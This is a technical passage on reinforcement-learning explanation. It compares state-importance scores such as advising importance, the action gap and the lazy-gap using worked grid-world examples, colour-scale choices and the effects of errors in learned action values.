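Two of those cells are also beside the goal. In one of them, row 1, column 2, moving left is worth 1, moving up into the wall 0.9, moving right 0.81 and moving down −1. The other two cells are three moves from the goal. In one of these, row 2, column 3, moving up is worth 0.81, moving right or down 0.656, and moving left −1.

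| Advising importance | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Goal | 2.000 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| Row 2 | 2.000 | Pit | 1.810 | 0.139 |
| Row 3 | 0.171 | 1.810 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Row 4 | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.059 |

| Action gap | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Goal | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Row 2 | 0.100 | Pit | 0.154 | 0 |
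| Row 3 | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advising importance beside the pit is 1 + γ^(d−1). The 1 is the penalty for falling in, and γ^(d−1) is the goal reward the agent loses by doing so. Only the second term shrinks with distance from the goal. Beside a pit 20 moves from the goal, the score would still be about 1.14, compared with about 0.026 on open floor at that distance.

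The pit has little effect on the action gap. In the two cells beside both the goal and the pit, the gap is still 0.1 because the second-best move is a harmless bump with or without the pit. In the two farther cells, it rises from 0 to 0.154. Each of these cells used to have two first moves that led to the goal equally quickly. The pit rules out one of them, so the second-best move is now a step away from the goal. A deeper pit would not change any of these gaps.

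A solid pillar in place of the pit would also raise the gap in the two farther cells to 0.081, because the agent could bump into it and try again. A high action gap therefore indicates that the agent has lost an alternative, but not whether that alternative was dangerous. Advising importance easily distinguishes a pit from a pillar, because with a pillar the four cells would score 0.19 and 0.154, as in the open grid.

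An agent can reach the goal without passing through every highlighted cell. It must pass through one of the two cells scoring 2.0, but if it starts in the far corner, it can avoid both cells scoring 1.81 by following the outer wall, and no route is shorter.

### When the floor is slippery

So far the outcome of every move has been certain. Sowerby and colleagues use a textbook grid world where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Adding the same slips to our pit grid lowers advising importance from 2.0 to about 1.41 in the two cells beside the goal, and from 1.81 to about 1.15 in the other two cells beside the pit.

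The scores are lower in the slippery world, even though it is more dangerous, because slipping makes the outcome depend less on which action the agent chooses. Beside the goal, the agent's best move now has a one in ten chance of ending in the pit, while an attempt to jump into the pit has a one in ten chance of ending at the goal.

The best action in row 2, column 3 also changes. It is now to move right, away from the pit, because moving up towards the goal risks a slip to the left, into the pit. Moving right is worth about 0.449 and moving up about 0.414. The action gap falls from 0.154 to about 0.03, so the choice between the shorter route and the safer one is now close in the cell that stood out most on the earlier action-gap map.

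### How much of the picture is discounting

The effect of the discount factor can be isolated in the open grid because the task is always to reach the goal by a shortest route. The table gives advising importance at four distances under different rewards and discount factors.

| Rewards and discount factor | Distance 1 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward of 1, γ = 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
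| Goal reward of 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Goal reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| Goal reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, γ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Goal reward of 1, γ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cell at distance 1 scores 16 times as much as a cell at distance 5 when γ = 0.5, but only about 1.5 times as much when γ = 0.9. As γ increases, the score of a cell at distance 5 rises until γ ≈ 0.82 and then falls. It is small at low γ because the distant goal adds little to the discounted return, and it shrinks again as γ approaches 1 because wasting two moves barely reduces that return.

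A cost of 1 per step with γ still at 0.9 changes each best value from γ^(d−1) to 10γ^(d−1) − 10. The subtraction cancels the −10, so every score is ten times as large and the ranking stays the same, as it did on Sowerby and colleagues' chain. With γ = 1 and the same cost, a wasted move lowers the return by 1 wherever it happens. Advising importance is then 2 in every cell where the agent can step away, and it no longer fades with distance from the goal. The shortest routes are still best, so an agent could behave identically under both settings and have very different maps.

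With γ = 1 and no step cost, every action has value 1, because the agent can always reach the goal later. Importance is therefore 0 in every cell, and a greedy agent that breaks ties badly might bump into a wall forever. In the pit grid, the same settings give an importance of 2 in the four cells beside the pit and 0 everywhere else. These values show the part of the earlier map that is not due to delay.

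Potential-based shaping cannot remove the fade because it does not change the differences between action values in each state. In a larger world with a key and a door, Jacq and colleagues also found that advising importance depended mostly on nearness to the reward.

The step cost matters more once there is a pit. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the action values in row 2, column 3 become −1.9 for moving up, −2 for moving into the pit and about −3.44 for either step away. Moving into the pit is now the second-best action because it ends the run and avoids the cost of further steps. The cell's advising importance is 1.54, less than the 1.71 of an ordinary cell at distance 2, so this side of the pit no longer stands out on the map. At γ = 1, the agent is indifferent between the goal and the pit in eight of the fourteen cells.

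A much smaller step cost avoids this problem. Sowerby and colleagues list a step cost of 0.04 as the original setting in the textbook grid, with rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for lava. In our grid with γ = 0.9, this step cost gives importance values of 2.0 and 1.74 beside the pit and at most 0.23 elsewhere. Before reading a map as showing danger, it helps to compare the penalty for failure with the total step cost of reaching the goal.

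To see which features of the map depend on discounting, we can solve the task again with γ close to 1 and a small step cost. States that still score high probably do so because of something in the layout, such as a pit. But the second map describes an agent with a different objective, so it can only supplement a map drawn with the original agent's discount factor.

### Choosing a colour scale

The pit grid has seven different advising scores. The next table shows where each falls on three colour scales, from 0 for the palest colour to 1 for the darkest. The linear scale divides each score by the largest, the logarithmic scale runs from the smallest score to the largest, and the rank scale spaces the seven scores evenly. The last column divides each score by the state's best action value.

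| Score | Cells | Linear | Logarithmic | Rank | Score ÷ best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | Beside the pit and the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.810 | Beside the pit only | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.23 |
| 0.171 | Other cells at distance 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.154 | Other cells at distance 3 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.139 | Distance 4 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
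| 0.125 | Distance 5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.059 | Far corner | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A linear scale keeps the scores in proportion. The pit dominates the map because its scores are more than ten times as high as any other, while the remaining ten cells all score below 0.09 and look almost white. The map fairly shows where a mistake could be serious, but it is of little use for comparing decisions elsewhere on the board.

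The rank scale has the opposite fault, because it makes the step from 1.81 to 0.171 look the same as the step from 0.171 to 0.154, although the first is nearly a hundred times as large. Rank colours suit a reader who wants to know which states an algorithm would select first. They should be shown with the scores, or the smooth gradient will make importance appear to decline gradually across the grid.

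Some researchers rescale linearly between the smallest and largest scores. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, compute advising importance in every cell of a taxi driver's grid and then apply

(score − smallest score) / (largest score − smallest score)

to set the shade of an arrow in each cell. This uses the full range of shades, but the shade of a cell then depends on every other cell. The cell in row 1, column 3 has the same four action values with and without the pit. On this scale it gets 0.85 in the open grid and 0.06 once the pit is there. The formula also gives one cell the darkest shade even if no decision on the board matters much, and the palest cell may still have a score above zero, as the far corner does here.

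Maps that will be compared need a common colour scale, preferably starting at zero. Otherwise the same colour could mean a loss of 0.19 on one map and 2 on the next. Printing the numbers in the cells also helps, and it lets readers who have trouble distinguishing colours use the map. Schleibaum and colleagues admitted only people without colour blindness to their user study, because colour blindness would have affected how well participants could recognise the explanations.

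### Logarithms and zero scores

A logarithmic colour scale becomes more useful as the grid grows. Discounting shrinks scores by a constant factor with each step from the goal, so distant cells become indistinguishable on a linear scale. In a corridor of 50 cells with the goal at one end and γ = 0.5, the largest action gap is about 10¹⁵ times the smallest.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied this spread in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They measured it as the standard deviation, over states, of the base-10 logarithm of the non-zero action gaps. For our corridor, it is about 0.67 at γ = 0.9 and 4.35 at γ = 0.5. In the 4 by 4 open grid it is only 0.04, so a linear scale works well there.

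The action-gap map also has zeros, which have no logarithm. Van Seijen and colleagues left them out of their measure. On a map, we can give them their own colour, or add a small constant to every score before taking logarithms. If the constant is too small, the map shows little more than which gaps are zero. In the pit grid, the non-zero gaps range from 0.081 to 0.154. Adding 0.01 puts the lowest of these at 0.79 of the colour range, with zero at the bottom, while adding one millionth puts it at 0.95. Van Seijen and colleagues had a related problem in their learning method, where too small a constant gave worthless actions very large negative logarithms.

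Two routes of equal length should also give equal action values, but rounding errors may make the computed values differ by about 10⁻¹⁶. This difference is invisible on a map with a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it appears as a random pattern of cells with tiny gaps. Treating any difference below a chosen tolerance as zero removes the pattern, provided the tolerance is larger than the error left by value iteration.

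### Dividing by the value of the state

If the fade comes from the factor γ^(d−1), dividing advising importance by the best action value removes it. The map then has the value 1 − γ², or 0.19, in every open cell where a step away is possible, which means that a wrong step there loses 19% of what the agent could have earned.

Taking logarithms of the action values *before* subtracting has much the same effect. In an open cell, ln γ^(d−1) − ln γ^(d+1) is 2 ln(1/γ), about 0.21 at any distance. Van Seijen and colleagues similarly train an agent on logarithms of its action values to even out the gaps. If the logarithm is taken of the finished importance score instead, the result still falls with distance, but at a steady rate.

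The correction also reverses the order of the cells beside the pit, where the divided score is 2.0 at distance 1 and 2.23 at distance 3. At distance 20 it would be about 8.4. Falling in is no worse there, but the agent's expected return is lower, so the loss is larger in proportion. Whether that is sensible depends on the reader's question. It is probably misleading for someone worried about damage to a robot.

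Unlike subtraction, division also depends on where zero lies. With a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.9, the best value beside the goal is 0 and all the others are negative, so the ratio is undefined there and has the wrong sign elsewhere.

The logarithm of an action value is undefined for negative values. Van Seijen and colleagues considered adding a constant large enough to make every value positive, but found that this did not even out the gaps at low discount factors, so they kept separate values for positive and negative rewards. An importance map can be split the same way. In the pit grid, one panel would show the loss of goal reward, which is 1 or 0.81 in the four cells beside the pit, and the other would show a penalty of 1 in those cells and nothing elsewhere.

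Their experiments are another reason not to treat the divided score as a better measure of importance in general. They trained agents on a chain of 50 states using features that overlapped neighbouring states, and learning failed when γ was low. Making all the gaps 100 times larger didn't help, and adding 100 to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, did no harm. They concluded that learning failed because the gaps differed in size between states. Their logarithmic method, which reduces those differences, learned well at low γ. A very wide range of gaps on a trained agent's map is therefore a reason to doubt its choices in the palest cells.

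### When a cell is more than a position

In all these grids, the agent's position is the whole state, but in other tasks the state often includes more. *Key2Door*, a task in *Breaking Habits* (2025), is a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6. The agent has to collect a key at the beginning and then open the door at the end. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step gives −0.01. A state consists of the position and whether the agent has the key, so each position corresponds to two states and the map needs two panels, one with the key and one without.

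Suppose the key is at 0, the door is at 6 and ends the run, γ is 0.9, and we ignore the small step cost. At position 3 with the key, moving right is worth 0.81 and moving left 0.656. Without the key, moving left is worth 0.430 and moving right 0.349, because the agent has to go back for the key first. Advising importance is therefore 0.154 in the panel with the key and 0.082 in the panel without it, and the best move is right in the first and left in the second.

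A single panel that averaged the action values over the two conditions would hide this. Right would be worth 0.579 and left 0.543, so the importance would be 0.036, lower than in either real state, because the two preferences largely cancel. The panels also differ at position 5, where importance is 0.19 with the key and 0.349 without it, because an agent that goes through the door without the key ends the run with no reward.

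When there are many conditions that the map doesn't show, drawing a panel for each is impractical. Schleibaum and colleagues' taxi task, for example, also includes predicted pick-up requests and the number of available taxis in every cell. To map the present moment, they hold these fixed and compute the action values with the taxi placed in each cell in turn. The map shows how importance varies with position under current conditions, so a different pattern of requests would need a new map.

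### Ties and cells the agent never enters

The action gap is zero both in cells where two moves tie for best, such as row 3, column 3 of our grid, and in cells where all four moves are equally good. Drawing an arrow for every best move distinguishes them, because the first kind of cell gets two arrows and the second gets four.

Cells that the agent cannot reach from its starting position should have a pattern or a neutral colour that is not on the scale. Value iteration scores them like any other cells, sometimes highly. For example, a pit inside a sealed room gives its neighbours an importance of at least 1, although the agent can never enter the room.

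Cells that the agent can reach but never does need a different mark. In *Key2Door*, every training run starts at position 2, so an agent that goes straight for the key never reaches position 4 without it. Exact action values are still correct for that state, but a trained agent's estimates may be wrong. *Breaking Habits* describes how an agent can learn to infer from its position that it has the key, and then head for the door without one. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves unexplored cells empty in its maps of Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes in the ice. The shading in those maps shows the probability of the agent's preferred action, so a caption has to name the quantity as well as the scale. On an importance map, printing the visit count in small type in each cell lets the reader see which high scores belong to decisions the agent has actually faced.

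## Reading the map when a task has keys, doors and bridges

In many tasks, the agent has to complete a step such as finding a key or getting through a door before it can earn any reward. These steps often don't stand out on maps of advising importance or the action gap, though a reader would probably expect them to.

### Three scores on one small world

Jacq and colleagues compared the scores on Key-Door-Treasure, a grid world with four rooms. The agent has to pick up a key, then open a door, then reach the treasure, which gives the only reward. They computed exact action values by value iteration and drew one set of maps for an agent without the key and another for an agent with it.

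The action gap highlighted every state along the optimal path about equally. Advising importance mostly depended on closeness to the reward and did not single out the key or the doors. The lazy-gap, with penalties of 0.03 and 0.05, highlighted only the states where the agent is about to pick up the key, pass through a door or reach the treasure.

As in the open grid, discounting makes both older scores shrink with distance from the reward, and neither rises beside a key or a door. Jacq and colleagues do not give the discount factor for these maps, but they used 0.99 in another experiment in this world. At that value, advising importance is about 0.020 beside the treasure and about 0.015 when the agent is about to take the key, if the treasure is 30 moves away at that point. The cell beside the key scores the same as any ordinary cell 30 moves from the treasure, although no run can succeed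 without the key.

Discounting shrinks both scores at the same rate, yet the action-gap map looks even along the path while the advising-importance map fades. The colour scales are a likely reason. The action gap is zero wherever two moves tie, so its scale has to start at zero, and a path cell at three quarters of the maximum still looks bright. Advising importance is well above zero almost everywhere. If its scale runs from the smallest score to the largest, a modest drop in score spans most of the colour range.

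### Why missing a door costs so little

A door scores like any other cell because of the continuation policy. Optimal action values are calculated as if the agent plays perfectly after a single mistake, so an agent that fails to go through a door goes through it on the next step, and the mistake causes only a short delay.

Suppose going through a door is worth 1, the only alternative is to stay put, and γ is 0.99. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, staying is worth 0.99 and the gap is 0.010. Now suppose that after this move the agent gets through the door with probability p on each step. The value V of standing at the door is then

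V = p + (1 − p)γV, which gives V = p / (1 − γ + γp).

Staying is worth γV, so the gap between going through and staying is

1 − γV = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γp).

| Chance of getting through on each later step | Gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 |

Every row has the same door, reward and subtraction. At p = 0.1, the gap is about nine times as large as for an agent that always corrects its mistake at once.

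### A room with one exit

The continuation policy has the same effect on the map of a whole room. For example, suppose a room of 3 by 3 cells has one exit, a doorway in the middle of the right-hand wall, and the goal is somewhere beyond it. Each move gives a reward of −1 and γ is 1, so the value of an action is minus the expected number of moves to the goal.

In a nine-cell room, an agent that moves at random from the cell beside the doorway needs 36 moves on average to step into the doorway. Suppose the doorway is blocked, so that the agent bumps into it and stays where it is. In the long run, the agent spends equal time in all nine cells and tries each of the four directions equally often, so it bumps into the blocked doorway on one move in 36. Each bump leaves the agent in the cell where it started, so the average wait for the first bump is the same as the average wait between bumps, which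 is 36 moves. For a room of N cells with one exit, the average is 4N.

Solving the equations for the other cells gives the following scores. These scores don't depend on what lies beyond the doorway, because every route to the goal goes through it.

| Cell | Advising importance, optimal continuation | Advising importance, random continuation | Best-minus-mean gap, optimal continuation | Best-minus-mean gap, random continuation |
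|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the doorway | 2 | 49 | 1.5 | 35 |
| Centre | 2 | 18 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Corners on the doorway's side | 2 | 15 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Middle of the top or bottom wall | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Middle of the far wall | 2 | 5.5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Far corners | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each score gives the cell beside the doorway the same value as the centre of the room under optimal continuation, but ranks it far above every other cell under random continuation. Changing the continuation policy therefore affects this map much more than changing the subtraction.

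Both sets of values are correct, but they measure different losses. The optimal values measure how much a well-trained agent loses from a single slip. If it misses the doorway, it turns round and loses only a move or two. The random values measure how much would be lost if the agent missed the doorway and nobody competent took over afterwards. They are probably more relevant to someone asking which parts of the task require skill.

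Measuring importance under optimal continuation does identify irreversible mistakes, such as falling into a pit or, in the corridor with a key and a door, going through the door without the key. Ferret's thesis has a chapter on whether actions are reversible, directly after the one on lazy-MDPs.

### Charging the agent for taking control

Jacq and colleagues let mistakes last longer by changing the task. The usual mathematical description of a task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which lists the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A *lazy-MDP* adds three things to it:

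1. A default policy, which can be any fixed way of acting. The simplest choice picks every action with equal probability.
2. A lazy action. When the agent chooses it, the default policy picks the move.
3. A fee, written η (eta), which the agent pays whenever it picks a move itself. The lazy action is free.

The result is still an MDP, so standard learning algorithms work on it unchanged. The agent now has to learn both when and how to act.

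Write V for the value of a state in the new task, after fees. Picking action a is worth

Q(s,a) = r − η + γV(s′),

averaged over the possible next states if the outcome is uncertain. Choosing the lazy action is worth the average of these values under the default policy, plus η, because the agent saves the fee on this move. Taking control is therefore better when the best Q(s,a) exceeds that average by more than η. The difference is the lazy-gap:

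Lazy-gap = max Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a|s) Q(s,a),

where μ(a|s) is the probability that the default policy picks a. The agent takes control when the lazy-gap is larger than the fee and otherwise hands over.

In the door example again, γ is 0.99, the fee is 0.03, and the default policy goes through with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. The agent expects to take control next time too, so V is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. Going through is worth 0.97, and staying is worth −0.03 + 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.930. The average under the default policy is about 0.934, so the lazy-gap is about 0.036. This is more than the fee, so the agent takes control.

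Without a fee, the lazy-gap at this door would be only 0.009. A fee raises it because an agent that misses the door is charged again for its next attempt. Once the fee exceeds about 0.083, the agent always hands over, and the lazy-gap stays at 0.083.

Raising the fee thus shifts the continuation policy used in the lazy-gap from the optimal policy to the default. At a fee of zero, the agent continues optimally, and with a uniformly random default the lazy-gap equals the best-minus-mean gap. At a very high fee, the default policy makes every later move. In our 3 by 3 room, raising the fee would change the lazy-gaps from the third column of scores to the fourth. For any fee between 12 and 35, the agent takes control only in the cell beside the doorway and moves at random everywhere else in the room.

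The default policy also determines how the lazy-gap relates to the other scores. When there is no penalty for overriding the default, the lazy-gap equals the action gap if the default always takes the second-best action, and advising importance if it always takes the worst.

Jacq and colleagues argue that when the default policy is uniformly random, the states where the agent hands over control are probably unimportant, because random moves are good enough there. When the default mixes optimal and random moves, they argue, the states where the agent takes control are probably important, because even nearly optimal play is not good enough there. For a given set of action values, a default that moves at random one time in ten and optimally otherwise has a lazy-gap one tenth as large as that of a fully random default. The gap then exceeds the penalty for taking control only in states where a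 random move would lose a lot of value.

### How high the fee can go

If the penalty for taking control is too low, the agent never hands over, and if it is too high, the agent never takes control. Jacq and colleagues derive both limits.

The upper limit is the largest lazy-gap in any state when the default policy makes all the later moves. At our door it is 0.083. Since the default policy is known, we can learn its action values with SARSA, a method similar to Q-learning that estimates the values of the policy being followed.

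The lower limit is harder to compute because an agent that nearly always takes control also expects to pay many later fees. Let Q* be the optimal action values in the original task, and let Z be the discounted number of steps left in the run if the agent acts optimally after its next move. The lower limit is the smallest value, over all states, of

(best Q* − average Q* under the default) / (1 + Z for the best action − average Z under the default).

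The numerator is the expected reward the agent loses by handing over once, and the denominator is the number of fees it saves. At the door, handing over loses 0.009 on average. It saves one fee now, but nine times out of ten the agent is still at the door and pays on the next step, so the saving is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109 of a fee. Handing over is worthwhile once 0.109η exceeds 0.009, so the limit on η is again about 0.083. The two limits are equal here because the example has only one decision.

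Jacq and colleagues confirmed the limits by solving two grid worlds at a range of fees, with a uniformly random default and with one that always takes the second-best action. The agent never took the lazy action when the fee was below the lower limit, and always took it when the fee was above the upper limit.

The limits still leave a wide choice of fees. In the exact solutions for Key-Door-Treasure, the agent took control in fewer states as the fee rose from 0.008 to 0.02 to 0.05. At 0.05, it took control only to move between rooms and near the treasure. No fee in this range is the correct one, so a statement that the agent takes control only at the doors needs to include the fee.

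### Rivers and Bridges

In Jacq and colleagues' other grid world, the agent has to cross three rivers on bridges to get from the start to the goal. Falling into the water gives a reward of −100, and reaching the goal gives 1. The default policy is optimal except on the bridges, where it moves at random. The lazy-gap was nonzero only on the bridges, and the agent took control only there.

The zeros off the bridges follow from the set-up. Where the default policy already takes the best action, the average value under the default equals the best value, so their difference is zero. The experiment confirms that the method finds the places where a default policy is bad, but the researchers designed the policy to behave badly in those places.

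A cell that scores zero here can still be dangerous. A cell on the riverbank is one wrong step from −100, so its advising importance is over 100, but the default policy never takes that step, so the lazy-gap is zero. With a uniformly random default and no fee, a bank cell with water on one side would score roughly 25, because one random move in four ends in the river. A bridge cell with water on both sides would score roughly 50.

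Jacq and colleagues represent the slipperiness of the bridges by making the default policy random, so an agent that takes control walks across without slipping. If the floor made every agent slip, as in our slippery pit grid, taking control would help less and the scores on the bridges would be lower.

This kind of map seems best suited to deciding when one controller should take over from another. Jacq and colleagues mention a self-driving car that lets a human drive except in critical situations. A map computed relative to a typical driver would show where the car would help most. It could leave out dangerous places that drivers already handle well.

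### How much the comparison settles

The comparison on Key-Door-Treasure illustrates well how the scores differ, but it is limited evidence that the lazy-gap is better. It covers one small world, and the researchers judged the maps by eye, against their own view that the key, the doors and the treasure are what matters. That view is reasonable, but it favours a score that finds necessary steps over one that finds dangerous cells, and Key-Door-Treasure has no pits or rivers that would make a cell dangerous.

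The comparison also changes several things at once. The action gap and advising importance use optimal values from the original task, while the lazy-gap uses an average, a fee and a different continuation policy. Jacq and colleagues did not map the best-minus-mean gap with optimal continuation, or advising importance with random continuation. Either map would have helped to show which change makes the doors stand out. Our 3 by 3 room suggests that the continuation policy is mostly responsible. If so, a simpler remedy is to compute the action values of a fallible policy and apply one of the usual formulas to them.

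The penalty for taking control needs tuning for each task. Jacq and colleagues set it at 0.04 in Bowling, 0.1 in Breakout and 0.5 in Ms. Pac-Man, the Atari games they use as illustrations. In Bowling, the agent took control only while preparing its throw and handed over once the ball was rolling. This matches intuition, but it isn't evidence for the lazy-gap over the other scores, because all of them are zero when no action can affect the outcome.

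The fee can also change what the agent does, which is a more serious difficulty for explanation. Jacq and colleagues added an apple to Key-Door-Treasure that gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the run. Ordinary Q-learning agents mostly took the apple. With a fee of 0.03, agents kept exploring, found the key and eventually learned to reach the treasure. With a fee of 0.05, they never took control. The lazy-MDP agents' scores on Atari games also varied with the fee. In Key-Door-Treasure, a lazy-gap map from the agents trained with a fee of 0.03 would show a key and doors that the original agent never used. The lazy-gap describes the agent trained with the fee, which may behave quite differently from the one that somebody wanted to understand.

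Jacq and colleagues' method identifies where taking control is worthwhile. They distinguish this from explanation, which they take to mean answering "why" questions about an agent's behaviour or the importance of its actions. A reader who sees a bright cell beside a door still has to work out that the door is the only way to the treasure.

### Important states are not always subgoals

A *subgoal* is a state that the agent tries to reach on its way to the final goal. Reading the bright cells on a map of advising importance as subgoals can be badly wrong. For example, the cells beside a pit are bright, but a sensible agent might prefer to avoid them. Readers may make this mistake because people often explain a route by listing subgoals.

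Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small version of Pac-Man. They trained one agent to eat all the food, with a penalty for eating the power pill, and computed advising importance in the states around it. The high-scoring states had Pac-Man right beside the pill, where nobody would tell a player to go, because the choice between eating it and moving away made a large difference. For a second agent, trained to hunt the ghost, the high-scoring states had Pac-Man fairly close to the ghost and able to move into its path. These are a few selected examples, but they follow directly from the formula.

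Luss and colleagues select subgoals using the agent's policy, not its action values. They compute the most likely path between each pair of states under this policy and group states that likely paths connect. From each group they choose states that lie on many of the paths out of it, with a penalty for near-duplicates. On a grid of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the chosen states were the doors. Where a room had two doors, the method ranked the one leading directly to the goal's room first.

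This method finds doors for a different reason than the lazy-gap does. It selects a door because many paths go through it, whether or not missing the door would lower the agent's return much. It would also select a doorway that an agent could hardly miss, such as one at the end of a narrow corridor. Luss and colleagues ran a study with people that compared their explanations with a set of decision rules, not with advising importance, so it doesn't show whether their method or advising importance helps people understand an agent better.

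Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, define importance by how hard a state is to avoid. A simulated agent starts from a state on its best path, makes a number of random moves, and then follows its policy to the goal. The state's importance is the proportion of trials in which the agent passes through it again. The agent nearly always returns to a doorway that it hasn't yet passed, but rarely returns to a state when there are many other ways to the goal.

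The experiment used a simulated grid world with a key, a door and a goal. The agent could turn, move forward, take the key and open or close the door, and the best path took about 20 steps. Importance was high when the agent picked up the key around step 7, went through the door at steps 14 to 16, and reached the goal at step 20. The lazy-gap identified the same three milestones on Key-Door-Treasure. In both methods, a mistake can last for more than one step, either because the agent keeps moving at random or because it is penalized for correcting its course.

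Sakai and colleagues tested the result as well as judging it by eye. They gave a new, untrained agent small extra rewards for reaching the two subgoals before the final goal, and counted how many episodes it needed to learn the best policy. It learned significantly faster than agents that received the same rewards at two other states on the path. When the comparison agents were rewarded at one of the same subgoals, the difference was not significant. This is evidence that the chosen states are useful milestones for a learner, but they may not help a person understand the agent.

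Sakai and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness to advising importance. During the random phase they rule out any move that would end the run, so a pit that ends the run can't raise a state's score. In our pit grid, the cell in row 2, column 3 has an advising importance of 1.81, but it won't necessarily score high on their measure, because an agent that wanders away from it can often reach the goal another way.

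The measure also misses important decisions that the agent can't easily return to. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a motorway interchange, where choosing the right exit matters a great deal. After a few random moves, the car has left the interchange and has no short way back, so the proportion of returns is low. For tasks like this, they suggest comparing the expected reward when the agent is allowed to take its best action with the expected reward when it isn't, which is again a difference between values.

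## Checking maps made from a trained network's values

We could solve our small grids exactly. In larger tasks, the action values usually come from a trained neural network, so we need to check them before trusting the map.

A greedy agent can play well with badly scaled values, because only their order affects its choice. In the cell beside the pit from the first example, the exact values are 0.9 for right, 0.81 for up, 0.729 for left and −1 for down. A network that estimated them as 0.9, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 would make the same move, so watching the agent play would not reveal the errors. But the cell's advising importance would be 0.5 instead of 1.9, and its action gap would be 0.4 instead of 0.09.

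Errors that are the same for every action don't affect the map, since adding 5 to all four values leaves the differences between them unchanged. Errors distort the map when they differ between actions in the same state.

### Small differences between large values

Suppose an agent is in a corridor, ten moves from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. Moving forward is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, bumping into a side wall is worth 0.904, and stepping back is worth 0.895. Advising importance is 0.018 and the action gap is 0.009. A 2% error in a single action value is also about 0.018, so if the network overestimates the bump by that much, the bump's value becomes 0.922 and the agent walks into the wall.

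Trained agents can have even smaller gaps relative to their values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average action gap of about 0.04 and an average state value of about 15 for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest. An error of half that gap is 0.13% of the state value.

Random errors also tend to raise the scores, because the highest estimate is likely to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. Suppose four actions are equally good and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both exact scores are zero, but the estimated advising importance averages about 0.021 and the estimated action gap about 0.007. The estimated advising importance of a state where the choice makes no difference would then typically be higher than the exact advising importance of the corridor cell.

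If no action value is wrong by more than δ, both scores are within 2δ of their exact values. Two states therefore keep their order if their exact scores differ by more than 4δ. In the pit grid, the lowest advising importance beside the pit is 1.81 and the highest elsewhere is 0.171, so action-value errors of up to 0.4 can't rank a cell elsewhere above one beside the pit. Errors of 0.005 could reorder the cells scoring 0.171 and 0.154.

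### The value of an action the agent avoids

Advising importance depends on the worst action's value, which is often the least trained because the agent seldom takes that action. An agent that has four actions and moves at random 1% of the time takes the worst one about once in 400 visits to a state. Suppose an agent beside the pit keeps its values in a table, starts the entry for down at zero, and has a learning rate of 0.01. Ten falls, which take about 4,000 visits, lower that entry only to about −0.096. Advising importance is then about 1.0 instead of 1.9, even if the best value is already correct.

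If the network overestimates an action so much that it ranks highest, the agent tries it and corrects the estimate from the result. The agent tries lower-ranked actions only through random exploration, so errors in their values are less likely to be corrected. The worst action's value can therefore stay too high or too low without changing how the agent plays.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on the same Atari data. Only one network in each pair chose moves during training. The other started from different random weights and learned from the same batches in the same order. The two networks usually gave similar values to the action the first one rated highest, but their values for other actions were less correlated. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than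 75% of states, averaged over 57 games.

The data evidently left the values of the other actions poorly determined. The second network is an extreme case because it never tests its own mistakes. But it did better relative to the first network when the first made more random moves and so collected more data on actions it would otherwise avoid.

More training doesn't necessarily help. Ostrovski and colleagues also froze a trained agent and kept training a copy of its network on data from the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. These agents also learn from a memory that holds only the most recent million moves, so early experience of a disaster eventually drops out of it.

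### Why fragile choices are usually cheap mistakes

The action gap has a partial safeguard that advising importance lacks, because choosing the wrong action loses little reward where the gap is small. Farahmand's bound on lost reward follows from this.

Suppose again that no action value is wrong by more than δ. The agent can choose the wrong action only where the exact gap is at most 2δ, so each wrong choice loses at most 2δ. Under Farahmand's assumption, the probability of meeting such a state, leaving out exact ties, is at most c(2δ)^ζ. The expected loss from one choice is therefore at most

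2δ × c(2δ)^ζ = c(2δ)^(1+ζ).

The agent may make similar mistakes on later moves, which can multiply the total by up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

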